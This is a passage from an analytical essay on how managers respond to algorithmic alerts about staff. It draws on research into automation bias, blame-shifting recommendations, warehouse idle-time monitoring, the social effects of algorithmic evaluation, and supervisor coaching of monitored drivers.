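Both biases are hard to identify in managers' responses to alerts about staff. To show that a manager was wrong to follow an alert, a researcher needs to know the right answer, and there may not be one. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* raises this difficulty about college admissions, where reviewers weigh several qualities that have no common scale. A manager faces a similar question when deciding whether a good worker's fourth absence merits a formal meeting. Frequent overrides are not enough to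 show aversion either, because when precision is 14%, a manager who overrides every alert is right 86% of the time.

Experimenters can set tasks with a known answer, which lets them tell whether people were right to follow advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were significantly more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The researchers counted any failure to follow correct advice as algorithm aversion, even if the participant had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Neither group consisted of managers deciding about staff, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a manager would follow a false alert.

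Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, reported a less reassuring result from 694 French professionals recruited through an online panel. All of them took part in hiring at their own organisations, and about half had at least three years' hiring experience. They read an advertisement for a human resources manager and two invented résumés, one of which clearly fitted the job better. Some participants received no recommendation. The others received one that favoured either the better or the worse applicant, from either the head of a recruitment agency or an algorithm made by a fictional start-up.

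The participants said they trusted the human expert more than the algorithm, yet when the algorithm recommended the worse applicant, they favoured that applicant. A manager's stated scepticism about software therefore doesn't reliably predict whether the manager will resist a false alert. However, the participants had only two short résumés to go on, while a manager who has worked with an employee for years has much more evidence for judging an alert.

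Managers are probably also more likely to overrule an alert when the error is obvious. Kyra Wilson, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, led a study of people who reviewed job applicants using biased AI recommendations. In HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, Wilson said that people were "perfectly willing" to accept the bias unless it was obvious. The same article cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they never rejected an applicant without human review. Human review offers limited protection if the reviewer notices only glaring errors. A mistaken absence alert for someone on approved leave is easier to spot than a slightly inflated risk score.

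In an experiment on AI rankings of applicants, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, found that participants who searched more widely for information made better selections, while those who did not search at all selected poorly. Reminding participants of their responsibility, or explaining the AI's possible shortcomings, did not alter this relationship. This supports the model's assumption that inquiry improves decisions. But the people who searched most may also have been the most careful, in which case searching explains only part of their better selections.

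### Why better alerts can mean less checking

More accurate alerts give a manager less reason to check them. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this for recruiters who receive advice from software. Its model is equivalent to the one above with *M* and *F* both equal to 1. In that case, checking is worthwhile only when the probability that the advice is right lies between *c* and 1 − *c*.

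Suppose a manager loses 1 point for acting on a false alert and 0.1 points for checking an alert. If 85% of alerts are right, the manager will check every one, because acting without checking would lose 0.15 points on average. If the checks are perfect, no employee suffers from a false alert. The employer then improves the software so that 92% of alerts are right. Acting without checking now loses 0.08 points on average, so the manager stops checking. The manager is slightly better off, but eight in every 100 employees with an alert now face action they don't deserve. Errors approach zero again only when the software becomes almost perfect. Dell'Acqua concedes that real checking is imperfect but argues that the same tension would remain.

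Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. They were to judge applicants only on mathematical ability, for which Dell'Acqua had objective test scores. Some worked alone, while others received recommendations from a lower-performing, high-performing or perfect AI system and knew which kind they had. Recruiters with better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with worse AI, who spent longer on the résumés, were less likely to pick the recommended applicant automatically and improved as they went along.

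Inattention cannot explain the whole result. A recruiter who follows a perfect system makes no mistakes, so any errors in that group must have come from overruling it. The overall effect came mainly from experienced recruiters, who improved on the weaker system's advice but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when the advice was very good. Some of them may have kept relying on their own judgement when they should have deferred. The experiment seems to show both biases, depending on who received the advice and how good it was.

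Dell'Acqua concludes that an organisation may sometimes get better decisions from worse AI. That would be a strange policy for alerts about staff, since worse alerts would put more innocent employees under suspicion. Making alerts easier to check, for example by showing the manager the incidents behind them, would address the same problem with less harm to employees. Many current alerts are far too inaccurate for this problem to arise anyway. At 14% precision, a manager who stops checking is more likely to have concluded that the alerts are useless than to trust them.

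### Overruling the software to protect a relationship

Unlike a recruiter screening strangers' résumés, a manager must keep working with an employee after giving them a poor rating. Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys studied how this affects managers' use of algorithms. The University of Western Australia, where Lin works, lists their article, *Tough Ratings, Tougher Sell*, as published online in *The Accounting Review* in January 2026.

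The researchers asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a hypothetical employee. An algorithm scored the employee's relationships with customers on the basis of customer feedback, and each manager could use its rating or rely on their own judgement. The researchers randomly varied whether the algorithm recommended a high or a low rating. They also gave each manager one of three degrees of control:

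- no power to adjust the algorithm
- power to adjust the final score ("output adjustment")
- power to change how much weight the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback ("process adjustment").

UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* reports that about 60% of managers used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, but only around 42% did when it recommended a low one. The managers who avoided the low rating tended to worry about damaging their relationship with the employee, and did not generally think the algorithm was technically flawed. *Using Algorithms to be Lenient*, the abstract of an earlier version of the study, attributes the difference to managers' wish to maintain the relationship.

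Letting managers adjust the calculation raised use of a low rating to 63%, about the same as for a high one, while letting them adjust the final score did not increase it. The researchers attribute the increase to managers feeling that they understood how the algorithm worked after changing the weights and seeing the score change. Neither the time managers spent experimenting nor their sense of autonomy explained the effect. When the rating was high, how much control managers had made no difference, presumably because they saw no need to question a result they liked. UNSW Business School describes this as motivated reasoning, the habit of examining unwelcome conclusions more critically than welcome ones.

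If the researchers divided the managers evenly among the six groups, each group had about 40 people, and the 63% has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way. Managers who could change the weights may also have arrived at a milder rating than the original, so their use of the algorithm doesn't necessarily mean they accepted its original rating.

This is still the most relevant of the experiments, because its participants were managers deciding about a subordinate. The employee was imaginary, so the managers risked no real friendship or working relationship, and the reluctance could well be stronger in an office. But a real manager may have to defend the rating to a superior, which could make leniency harder.

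Most alerts resemble the low rating, because they tell a manager that something is wrong. Quit alerts are a partial exception, since the employee may welcome the conversation. For other alerts, the experiment suggests that managers will often overrule them for reasons unrelated to accuracy. If managers do this to protect relationships they value, employees they dislike have less protection against false alerts than employees they like.

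The basic model needs a small change to allow for this, because confronting an employee can harm the relationship even when the alert is right. Let *r* be the cost of that harm. Acting now costs *r* every time, plus *F* when the alert is false, and the cut-off becomes

*p* > (*F* + *r*) / (*F* + *M*).

With *F* = 1, *M* = 10 and *r* = 1, the cut-off is 2/11, or about 18%. The manager who would have acted under heavy blame on an alert with a 14% chance of being correct now ignores it. If *r* is greater than *M*, the cut-off exceeds 100%, and the manager will not act even on an alert that is certainly correct, so more accurate software would not change the decision. This may partly explain why the southwestern police sergeants took formal action so rarely.

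### Recommendations and blame

An alert can report a fact, such as four absences, or recommend a response, such as a formal meeting. The difference matters because a manager can blame the system for a response it recommended.

The best evidence comes from courts. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. Judges could already see an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants whose predicted risk was low or moderate. The risk calculation stayed the same, so judges who had been reading the predictions learned nothing new about the defendants.

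Lenient decisions, meaning those without money bail, nevertheless rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk cases. Part of this rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored the predictions, because the new policy also required them to consider risk. Albright estimated that judges had already used the predictions in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the rest, Albright concluded that the recommendation alone had increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

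Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public may blame the judge. If the judge followed an official recommendation, some of that blame goes to whoever designed it. The results fit this account but do not rule out others, such as that judges read the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted from them.

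A recommendation could affect managers in the same way. Suppose *M* = 4 and *F* = 1, so the cut-off is 20% and a manager ignores an alert with 14% precision. If the software recommends a formal meeting and the manager expects to bear only half the blame for a mistaken one, *F* falls to 0.5, the cut-off drops to about 11%, and the manager acts. Employers that want managers to exercise judgement therefore have a reason to send them the facts without a proposed penalty. However, managers differ from elected or publicly prominent judges, and the public rarely hears about a mistaken warning at work, so we can't infer the size of the effect in an office from its size in Kentucky.

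### Alert fatigue and time pressure

Alert fatigue means that people pay less attention to alerts as more arrive, especially when many prove false. It can begin as reasonable learning. A manager who looks into five alerts with 14% precision has a 47% chance of finding nothing wrong in any of them. A manager who finds nothing might guess that only one alert in 20 is right. At that estimate, even a manager who faces heavy blame (*M* = 10, *F* = 1) will ignore the next alert unless asking is easy. The manager has underestimated the system from a small sample, much as people do in experiments on algorithm aversion.

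Practitioners describe a similar problem with predictions of who will quit. In *Ask The Analyst* (2026), the human resources publication UNLEASH asked analysts why some employers act on these predictions while others are overwhelmed by them. Michael Rochelle of Brandon Hall Group described a "list trap", in which managers get a growing list of names with little context or guidance and eventually do nothing. Nicole Roberts of 3Sixty Insights said that without a plan for responding, the model becomes another dashboard that creates alert fatigue. These are the opinions of people who advise employers, and they did not measure how managers' responses changed as the lists grew.

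A manager can have a better reason than fatigue for not acting on an alert. Cheney Hamilton of Bloor Research argued in the same article that employees persuaded to stay tend to leave within six to twelve months anyway. If that is true, a manager who ignores a correct quit alert loses little, because acting would only have delayed the departure. *M* should include only the harm the manager could have prevented.

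Asking about twenty alerts, at half an hour each, takes ten hours, which few managers can spare in a week. A manager without time to ask must either act on an alert or ignore it, and the choice depends on which mistake is more likely to cause trouble. In the model, the manager with *M* = 4 ignores the alerts and the one with *M* = 10 acts on them all. Overwork can therefore lead managers either to neglect alerts or to discipline staff automatically. This may explain why the analysts describe inaction, while *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which time pressure and complex tasks seemed to increase people's reliance on software.

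*Computer Says No* (2021) describes automation bias as a mental shortcut in which people follow a recommendation instead of looking for information. Reducing people's mental workload or making them feel accountable for the decision weakens the bias. Most of this research concerns automated systems in general, and managers may respond differently to alerts about their own staff.

Managers sometimes ignore alerts even when they receive few of them. The southwestern sergeants each received only a handful in seven years, yet they almost never took formal action.

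If managers get too many alerts, the employer can send fewer or tell managers which to answer first. Rebecca Wettemann of Valoir, another analyst UNLEASH consulted, recommends ranking quit alerts by how likely the employee is to leave and how much the loss would hurt the business. This is roughly a ranking by *pM*, and it makes sense when the employer's main concern is the cost of replacing people. It would work badly for alerts about fatigue or crash risk, because a junior driver who is easy to replace is in as much danger as a senior one.

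## Do alerts replace conversation between managers and employees?

Alerts can replace some conversations between managers and employees and prompt others. A manager who already has the figures does not need to ask how the work is going, and can act on an alert or ignore it without speaking to the employee. But a manager who wants to know why the figures look odd has to ask, often about something neither would otherwise have mentioned. Studies of warehouses, where software measures workers unusually closely, contain evidence of both. Managers there still talk to workers, but often about gaps in the data, which workers have to do most of the work of explaining.

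### The case that managers withdraw

Craig Gent, a British writer and researcher, studied warehouse pickers and couriers in the UK for a 2018 doctoral thesis and a later book. In *Cyberboss*, an extract from the book published by openDemocracy, Gent defines algorithmic management more narrowly than most researchers, as a computer system that directs, tracks and assesses workers in real time without relying on a human manager to control it. He also says people tend to treat a computer's calculations as objective or even infallible. A supervisor who believes this has little reason to ask a worker whether a low figure is fair.

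*Algorithmic Management* (Wood, 2021), a review for the European Commission's research centre, quotes a worker from Gent's thesis who says that a supervisor from the temporary work agency shows slow pickers a print-out of their pick rate up to the last half-hour. If the rate is below about 90% of the target, the supervisor tells them to work harder. At one warehouse Gent studied, workers received a text message on the morning of a shift confirming or cancelling it, depending on their productivity the day before, so nobody had to speak to them.

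Wood's review includes similar findings from other research on Amazon. Managers at a British warehouse told the slowest tenth of workers to speed up, and managers in Italy held individual "feedback sessions" to tell workers they were missing the team's targets. Wood concludes that warehouse supervisors trust the metrics a great deal, and that their job may be turning into one of giving encouragement and tips.

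Apart from the text messages, these are all conversations of a kind, but the manager asks no questions. The worker with the print-out can explain that the aisle was blocked, but the supervisor will still expect a higher number. Managers in this account no longer judge whether the figures are right, though they may still talk to workers every day.

Reviewers of Gent's book disagree about how absent managers are. Protean's *The Workplace Arms Race* (2025) describes managers who may appear only "to poke or prod" their employees. Kohlbry's *The Last Manager* highlights a passage in which Gent gives managers a larger role. In that passage, software does the calculating and devices keep workers from talking to one another, so managers turn to what Gent calls "humanistic intervention", resolving problems by dealing with workers directly. A manager could do this warmly and often while still treating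 the software's number as settled.

Some managers don't question the figures, perhaps because they have lost authority. Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic management in a work context* that these systems can strengthen management as a whole while weakening individual managers. A supervisor who can't change a target or a ranking has little to offer a worker who objects to it, and may prefer to avoid the subject.

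Gent's evidence comes from a small number of British workplaces, and Protean criticises the book for generalising from them to the global logistics industry. Many of the jobs also have high turnover, and a supervisor who doesn't expect to see a worker next month has less reason to listen than an office manager who has worked with the same team for years. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, 2024), a case study in logistics, found "narrow limits" to automating management decisions in conventional companies, compared with platforms such as Uber. In conventional companies, managers, engineers, data scientists and workers' representatives negotiate over what the software should measure and how to use the results, so some of the conversation takes place before any alert exists.

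### An idle-time alert, step by step

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes a different role for managers in Amazon's American warehouses. For two years from September 2020, Cheon followed three online communities run by warehouse workers, at times for 20 hours a week or more. Cheon also interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 states, for an average of 81 minutes each. The workers' accounts show what happens with an alert about idle time from beginning to end.

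Workers who stow, pick or pack goods scan barcodes all day, and the software measures the time between scans. According to posts in the online communities, Amazon expects a newly hired picker to handle more than 200 items an hour, or about one every 18 seconds. In peak season it expects 420, or about one every nine seconds.

The system records "time off task" if no scan arrives for a few minutes. One worker put the limit at two or three minutes, while Cheon and Erickson elsewhere give it as three to five. Both limits are much shorter than the ten minutes used in Amazon's French warehouses. In three minutes, a worker would scan ten items at a rate of 200 an hour, or 21 at 420 an hour.

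This is a threshold rule. It may accurately detect that a worker hasn't scanned anything, but it can't distinguish a worker who is resting from one whose scanner has logged them out. Some legitimate work also involves no scanning. One interviewee who trained new staff entered a labour code by hand, because otherwise the computer would show them doing nothing. Entering the code explains the gap to the software in advance, so the worker may never discuss it with the manager.

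Without such a code, the manager asks the worker what happened. One interviewee called the worker's answer "bridging" the dead time. Another described having to account for 20 minutes of inactivity with "varying levels of success". Even an honest worker can find this hard, because they may have had no reason to remember those 20 minutes and may have no evidence of what they were doing.

The manager can clear the record or take no further action if they believe the worker's explanation, or give a verbal warning and escalate the matter if they don't. A worker told Cheon that more than two hours of recorded time off task would mean "instant termination".

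Cheon and Erickson call the manager in this exchange a "context prober", someone who checks whether an unusually low figure has an innocent cause and corrects the figure if it does. They contrast this with Gent's absent managers. An Amazon worker's answer can change the outcome, while the picker with the print-out could only be told to hurry. Even when the target is strict, the outcome can depend on whether the manager accepts the worker's reason. One interviewee said that reaching 99.6% of the target rate (for example, 1,992 items in a shift with a target of 2,000) counted as underperforming if the manager didn't think there was a good reason.

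By Bovens' definition, the exchange is a full case of accountability, but only for the worker, who has to justify a three-minute gap. The manager doesn't have to tell the worker why a colleague with the same gap got no warning.

The worker may also know less about the system than the manager. Some interviewees at first had to guess how Amazon measured their work. One found out about the measurement only when managers quoted the number of packages that worker had handled that week, and looked for answers online instead of asking a manager. Workers who don't know which activities the software misses can't easily point out that it has missed one.

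### Whose explanation a manager believes

Several of the workers thought their records depended on how well they got on with their managers. The system wrongly showed one worker on break for an hour, and when managers asked why, they accepted the worker's denial. The worker put this down to being lucky enough to have "a decent relationship with management", and said other people could get into trouble over the same error.

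Two employees with identical gaps and equally true explanations could therefore end up with different records, one clean and one with a warning. Anyone who later read those records, such as a senior manager choosing whom to promote, might think the difference reflected the workers themselves. The employer can't fix this just by taking away the manager's discretion, because the manager also uses it to correct false alerts. Without it, every worker with a faulty scanner would get the warning.

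Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe found a similar concern about managers in call centres when they interviewed 34 telecommunications workers in the UK and Greece about new data-driven technologies. The workers worried about the tools themselves, but tended to trace those worries to the company's culture, its business model and their relationships with managers.

A manager may also have a personal interest in what the record shows. Amazon measures throughput per hour, which is volume divided by hours worked. One of Cheon's interviewees said that managers often "hide hours" in the system so that poor throughput doesn't reflect badly on them. If 20 people work ten hours each and process 20,000 items, they average 100 an hour. If the manager removes ten of the 200 hours from the calculation, the average rises to about 105, although nobody has worked any faster. An edit like this can correct a real error,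 such as counting time lost to a broken conveyor, or it can disguise bad planning, and someone who sees only the final figure can't tell which.

The claim about hidden hours comes from a single worker. Cheon had no access to the warehouses and interviewed no managers. Many workers declined to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements and some because they suspected Cheon worked for Amazon. The study shows that these conversations happen and matter to workers, but not how often managers clear a gap or how often they are right to do so.

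Managers would probably point out that some explanations are untrue, and the workers' own accounts support this. One interviewee would ask a friend at a nearby station to come over after two or three minutes and scan an item so that the system recorded no idle time. Others opened a menu on the workstation screen before going to the toilet, because time in that menu did not count towards the gap since the last scan. These tricks are understandable, and going to the toilet is hardly misconduct. But the tricks give managers a reason to doubt workers who are telling the truth, and they let workers avoid talking to their managers by keeping idle time off the record.

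The study's closest evidence of a manager's point of view comes from workers who had helped to run a shift. One said that on busy days it was easy to send someone to pick for ten hours and "forget to even say hi". Another, who had worked with the inventory data, described coming to see a colleague as "an abstraction of who the person is". These accounts support Gent's description of withdrawal. Ordinary conversation can fade in the same warehouse where managers question workers about every unexplained gap.

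### Managers who try to soften the numbers

Some managers respond to close measurement by becoming friendlier. *Orchestrating Friendship Within a Firm* (Kessinger, 2021), a thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports a field study of a digital marketing company that evaluated employees in real time with detailed performance data. Earlier research had linked such evaluation to stress, fear of telling managers bad news, and pressure to improve one's own results at the expense of learning or working with others.

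Many managers at the company did what Kessinger calls "orchestrating friendship". To soften the evaluation, they gave employees emotional support, talked informally about their own lives, and tried to create a communal, highly personal atmosphere. Kessinger found that this may have reduced some of the harm to employees, but that it also had unintended drawbacks for the middle managers and, through them, for the senior managers who employed them.

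A manager who has confided in an employee may find it more awkward to raise a bad score with them. This awkwardness is the *r* in the earlier model of when managers act on alerts. Supporting a whole team emotionally also takes time and energy, on top of the work the company measures. The employee may also wonder whether the friendship is real.

An employee who expects an alert to reveal a problem anyway might as well mention it first. But if the manager will hold the admission against them, the employee is better off staying quiet and hoping that the figures recover. Managers who want to hear about problems early therefore need employees to believe that candour won't count against them, and being friendly is one way to persuade them. A field study of one company can't establish that friendliness caused the better outcomes, since the friendly managers may also have been better managers in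 other ways. The company's measures were also broader than alerts, because everyone could see the figures all the time, not only when someone crossed a threshold.

### Experiments on evaluation by software

Researchers have run experiments on how people behave when software, instead of a person, evaluates them. The results concern effort and helpfulness rather than conversation with a manager, but they are relevant to whether team members keep talking to and helping each other.

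Granulo and Caprioli (2024), in *Deployment of algorithms in management tasks reduces prosocial motivation*, report five studies with 3,153 participants in all. The researchers describe several of them in TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024). In the first, a survey of workers in transport, distribution and logistics, those managed by algorithms were less inclined to help colleagues, even after the researchers allowed for differences in job satisfaction, income, gender and organisation size. Other differences between the workplaces could still explain the result.

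The researchers ran a field experiment with a German van-rental company. They paid about 1,000 gig workers to write advertising slogans and randomly divided them into two groups. An algorithm guided and evaluated one group, and a person did the same for the other. Afterwards, the researchers invited all the workers to advise others on writing a good slogan. The workers under the algorithm gave roughly 20% less advice, and their advice was of lower quality. Their slogans were about as good as the other group's, so an employer who measured only the slogans would have missed this difference.

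Another study asked participants to read about a workplace where the manager either evaluated performance or planned schedules, alone or with an algorithm's help. The algorithm reduced people's motivation to help others only when the task was evaluation. Of these studies, this one's setup is the most similar to an alert system, because a human manager remained in charge and used the software's output. The result suggests that keeping a manager involved doesn't by itself prevent the effect, although people may respond differently in a real workplace than when reading about an imaginary one.

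Granulo and Caprioli attribute the effect to objectification, meaning that people managed by algorithms become more likely to see others as objects. The Amazon workers described something similar about helping to run a shift. In the survey, the effect was weaker where workers had regular social contact. The gig workers in the slogan experiment had no colleagues in the usual sense and were advising strangers. People in an established team have other reasons to help each other, so the 20% figure may overstate the effect there.

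*Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Abel, Dawi and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI evaluation affects effort. The study recruited 1,491 American volunteers to write fundraising messages for a charity that fights food insecurity. It randomly varied whether a person or an AI system would evaluate the messages, and whether volunteers received performance pay. AI evaluation reduced effort by 11% to 14% among volunteers with little commitment to the cause, and had no effect on those who were strongly committed. Performance pay did not make up for the loss.

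The main reason seems to have been that volunteers thought the AI was worse at recognising good work. Telling them that the algorithm explicitly applied human criteria did not help. Employers may therefore struggle to win people over by explaining that the software applies their manager's standards. The van-rental experiment found no difference in the quality of the work, while Abel and colleagues found a difference in effort. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the gig workers were doing a paid job, and people can put less effort into a short text without making it noticeably worse.

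People accept software in some roles. UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment in a distribution warehouse in Alibaba's network in China, where researchers led some pickers to believe that an algorithm set their workload and others to believe that a manager did. Those who believed it was the algorithm thought the allocation was fairer. An algorithm has no favourites, which matters a lot when someone has to assign heavy and light loads. In evaluation, people seem to care more that someone understands the circumstances. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025), a study of online crowdworkers, likewise argues that the loss of context is central to whether workers comply with monitoring or resist it.

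These experiments compared evaluation or allocation by software with the same task done by a person. None tested an alert to a manager about an existing employee, which usually leaves the decision to the manager. If people mainly resent being judged without context, an alert followed by a proper conversation should do less damage than an automatic score. The study in which managers used an algorithm to evaluate staff gives some reason to doubt this, but its participants did not read about managers who first asked employees for their side.

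### Alerts about mood, burnout and the intention to quit

An idle-time alert is about something the worker did, so the worker and the manager can at least agree that, for example, a scanner recorded nothing for 20 minutes. An alert about mood, burnout or quitting is about what an employee feels or plans, which the employee may have decided not to tell the manager or may not have put into words yet.

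Some of these inferences come from workers' voices and faces. Wood describes Cogito, a program for call centres that analyses speech during calls. It displays a coffee cup if an agent sounds sleepy, and both agents and managers can see its assessments. Amazon has installed cameras in some delivery vans that can detect yawning, tell the driver to take a 15-minute break and report unsafe behaviour to managers. Jarrahi and colleagues mention companies that analyse the sentiment of whole teams to assess their "vibes" and so raise productivity and compliance.

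Before such tools, a tired or unhappy employee could choose whether, when and how much to tell their manager. They might mention poor sleep without mentioning the divorce behind it, or wait until after a pay review to say they were thinking of leaving. An alert takes away this choice even if the manager means well. The employee may also lose the goodwill that people often earn by being open, because the manager already knows.

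The manager then has to decide whether to mention the alert. Telling employees that software has flagged them as burning out is honest, but it pressures them to discuss a private matter. It is gentler to ask how things are going, but then the manager is hiding the reason for the question, and the employee may answer casually without knowing that the answer is being compared with a score. If the employee later learns about the score, every earlier friendly question may start to look like surveillance. A manager might avoid both problems by saying nothing, in which case the alert has made an ordinary conversation less likely.

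Asking an employee about a predicted resignation also settles less than asking a warehouse worker about an alert. A worker who blames a stopped conveyor can point to other people who saw it stop, but an employee can't prove that they are not planning to resign. Suppose that in the earlier example of 1,000 staff, the 20 people with a problem are now planning to quit, and the software again produces 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones. All 98 employees with false alerts truthfully say that they have no plans to leave. The more of the other 16 who say the same, the less the manager can learn from a denial.

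| Share of the 16 who deny it | Total denials | Denials that are untrue | Chance that an employee who denies it is planning to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 0 | 0% |
| Half | 106 | 8 | 8% |
| Three-quarters | 110 | 12 | 11% |
| All | 114 | 16 | 14% |

If everyone who plans to leave denies it, the manager learns nothing from the conversation, and the chance that the employee is leaving stays at 14%. Even if half of them admit it, a loyal employee who truthfully denies it still appears to the manager almost four times as likely to be leaving as the average member of staff, whose chance is 2%, and can do nothing more to correct that impression.

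There is still a good argument for wellbeing alerts. Some people never ask for help, particularly in jobs where colleagues might see it as weakness, and a manager with a large team may not notice who is struggling. Even a false alert can give a manager an excuse to ask, as it did for some police supervisors. But the police alerts were based on counts of events, so a sergeant could ask about stress and let the officer decide how much to say.

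Alerts about an employee's circumstances seem easier to discuss than alerts about their state of mind. A manager who learns that someone has worked 60 hours a week for a month can raise the hours openly and offer to reduce them, and the employee can choose whether to mention exhaustion. The offer makes sense even if the employee feels fine. A burnout score calculated from the tone of the employee's messages doesn't give the manager such a neutral way to start the conversation. It also gives employees a reason to write more cheerfully than they feel, which would make the score less accurate and make it harder for colleagues to see that they need help.

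### When the alert is about the manager

Data about employees can also reveal how their manager behaves. Frequent overtime in one team may be due to the manager's planning, and several people likely to quit may have the same boss. Jarrahi and colleagues describe "refractive" surveillance, in which an organisation monitors one group and uses the results to control another. Police forces, for example, introduced technology to track crime and later used it to monitor their own officers. An employer can monitor managers in the same way by combining a team's figures and sending an alert to the manager's superior.

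Amazon also asks employees about their managers directly. Two of Cheon's interviewees said that the surveys workers see when they log in ask whether their manager treats them "more like a number than a person". If a poor result triggered a message to a senior manager, it would be an alert about their manager's conduct, and it would give workers some influence over a relationship in which they usually have to explain themselves.

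Alerts about managers would have the same problem with precision as alerts about other staff, and the small size of most teams makes it worse. Suppose that an employer has 100 managers with ten employees each, and sends an alert when at least three of the ten complain in a survey. Under the 95 ordinary managers, each employee has a 10% chance of complaining, perhaps because of a bad day. Under the five managers who treat people badly, the chance is 40%. If employees answer independently of each other, the alerts will on average flag about four of the five bad managers and about seven of the 95 ordinary ones, so only about 38% of the alerts will be correct.

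Repeating the survey every month and counting each result separately would produce more false alerts. If each month's answers are independent, an ordinary manager with a 7% chance of a false alert in any month has a 58% chance of at least one in a year. Averaging the answers over several months would be more reliable, but a harsh manager would stay in place longer before anyone intervened.

An alert that tells a senior manager when workers report being treated as numbers could improve conversation or damage it. A manager who knows that workers will report this has a reason to greet them and to listen when they explain a gap in their work, but also a reason to avoid telling anyone that their work is poor. In a team of three or four, the manager may try to guess who complained, and employees who expect this may give whichever answer causes the least trouble. The senior manager still has to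 talk to the manager about the alert, much as a warehouse manager has to ask a worker about a gap between scans, because the figures show that something happened but only the people involved can explain it.

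## Does a conversation after an alert improve outcomes?

The evidence from the southwestern police department doesn't show whether talking to an employee after an alert helps, because the sergeants chose how thorough to be. Three field studies provide better evidence because someone decided beforehand which employees would have a conversation. Coaching by supervisors made commercial drivers safer, private conversations reduced quitting in a chain of spas, and respectful meetings with sergeants led to fewer arrests by Seattle police officers, at least for a week. None of the studies establishes that conversations help most when an alert determines which employees have them, and two contain hints that they help less in that case.

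### Coaching drivers with video of their own driving

*Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) compared two responses to risky driving: an automatic warning light and a conversation with a supervisor. Most of the researchers worked for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research agency for workplace safety. They followed 315 vehicles at 20 sites between April 2012 and July 2014. About half were pickup trucks that technicians drove to oil and gas operations, and the rest were refrigerated trucks that delivered to convenience stores.

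Each vehicle had two cameras, one facing the road and one facing the driver, and a sensor that detected sudden movements such as hard braking and swerving. When a movement passed a set threshold, the system saved a 30-second clip. Trained observers at the system's supplier checked the clips for about 60 kinds of risky behaviour, such as texting or running a stop sign, and each clip received a severity score from 0 to 4. The alerts did not use a predictive score.

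The warning light sat near the rear-view mirror. It stayed green during safe driving and flashed yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre, but supervisors received no report of these flashes. For the coaching, supervisors logged in to see their drivers' clips, and clips scoring 3 or 4 were marked for attention. They aimed to meet privately with every driver who had such a clip that same week. Together they watched the clip and discussed safer habits and company rules. The supervisors' training encouraged a positive tone, like that of a sports coach reviewing a match with a player. The lights remained in use during the coaching period.

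One group of sites had lights alone and later lights with coaching, a second had these stages in reverse order, and a control group had neither lights nor coaching. All three began and ended with a period without individual feedback. The researchers randomised the 13 oil and gas sites but not the seven delivery sites, so the study is only partly a true experiment. If the delivery company put its keenest supervisors in the coaching groups, for example, coaching would look more effective than it is. Every site, including the control sites, also displayed a weekly graph of its drivers' combined safe miles, which may have made the groups' results more alike.

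The researchers measured outcomes by taking one random clip per vehicle per day, recorded at a fixed threshold, and counting how many scored 3 or 4. They had 59,718 usable clips and reported the results as odds ratios.

The odds of a severe clip are the number of severe clips divided by the number of other clips. Before any individual feedback, the two groups that would receive it had 628 severe clips and 5,353 others, for odds of about 0.117. During coaching they had 1,024 and 16,035, for odds of about 0.064, which is 0.544 times the earlier odds. The control group's odds also fell, to 0.757 times their earlier level. Dividing 0.544 by 0.757 gives an odds ratio of about 0.72, so the coached groups' odds were about 28% lower than if they had fallen only in proportion to the control group's.

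The published ratio is 0.52, a larger benefit than the calculation above gives. The published model estimates the change in each group separately and allows for repeated clips from the same vehicle, while the calculation above pools the clips. Both estimates favour coaching, but the gap between them is a reason not to rely too much on the exact size of the benefit. The table gives the published ratios, with their 95% intervals in brackets.

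| Comparison | Severe risky driving | Driving without a seat belt |
|---|---|---|
| Lights alone, against control | 0.86 (0.51 to 1.43) | 0.66 (0.30 to 1.45) |
| Lights and coaching, against control | 0.52 (0.33 to 0.82) | 0.18 (0.08 to 0.41) |
| Lights and coaching, against lights alone | 0.61 (0.43 to 0.86) | 0.27 (0.15 to 0.48) |
| After feedback ended, against control | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.60) | 0.57 (0.16 to 2.00) |

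Coaching with lights clearly worked better than lights alone. The effect of lights alone is less clear, because the interval runs from nearly halving the odds of severe driving to raising them by 43%. The comparison also put the lights at a disadvantage because they reacted only to harsh manoeuvres and could not warn drivers about using a phone or leaving a seat belt unfastened. Unfastened belts made up about 41% of the risky behaviour the observers recorded. If the lights taught drivers to brake more gently, some days would have produced no clips, and the study's measure would have missed that improvement.

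The order of the stages made no detectable difference. The researchers compared the average improvement across both stages in the two groups and found an odds ratio of 1.10, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.86, so a fairly large effect in either direction is still possible. They had expected lights to work better once drivers had seen themselves on video. Severe clips were slightly rarer when lights followed coaching (6.7%) than when lights came first (7.5%). To keep any effect of earlier coaching out of the main comparison, they took their figures for lights alone only from the group that had lights first.

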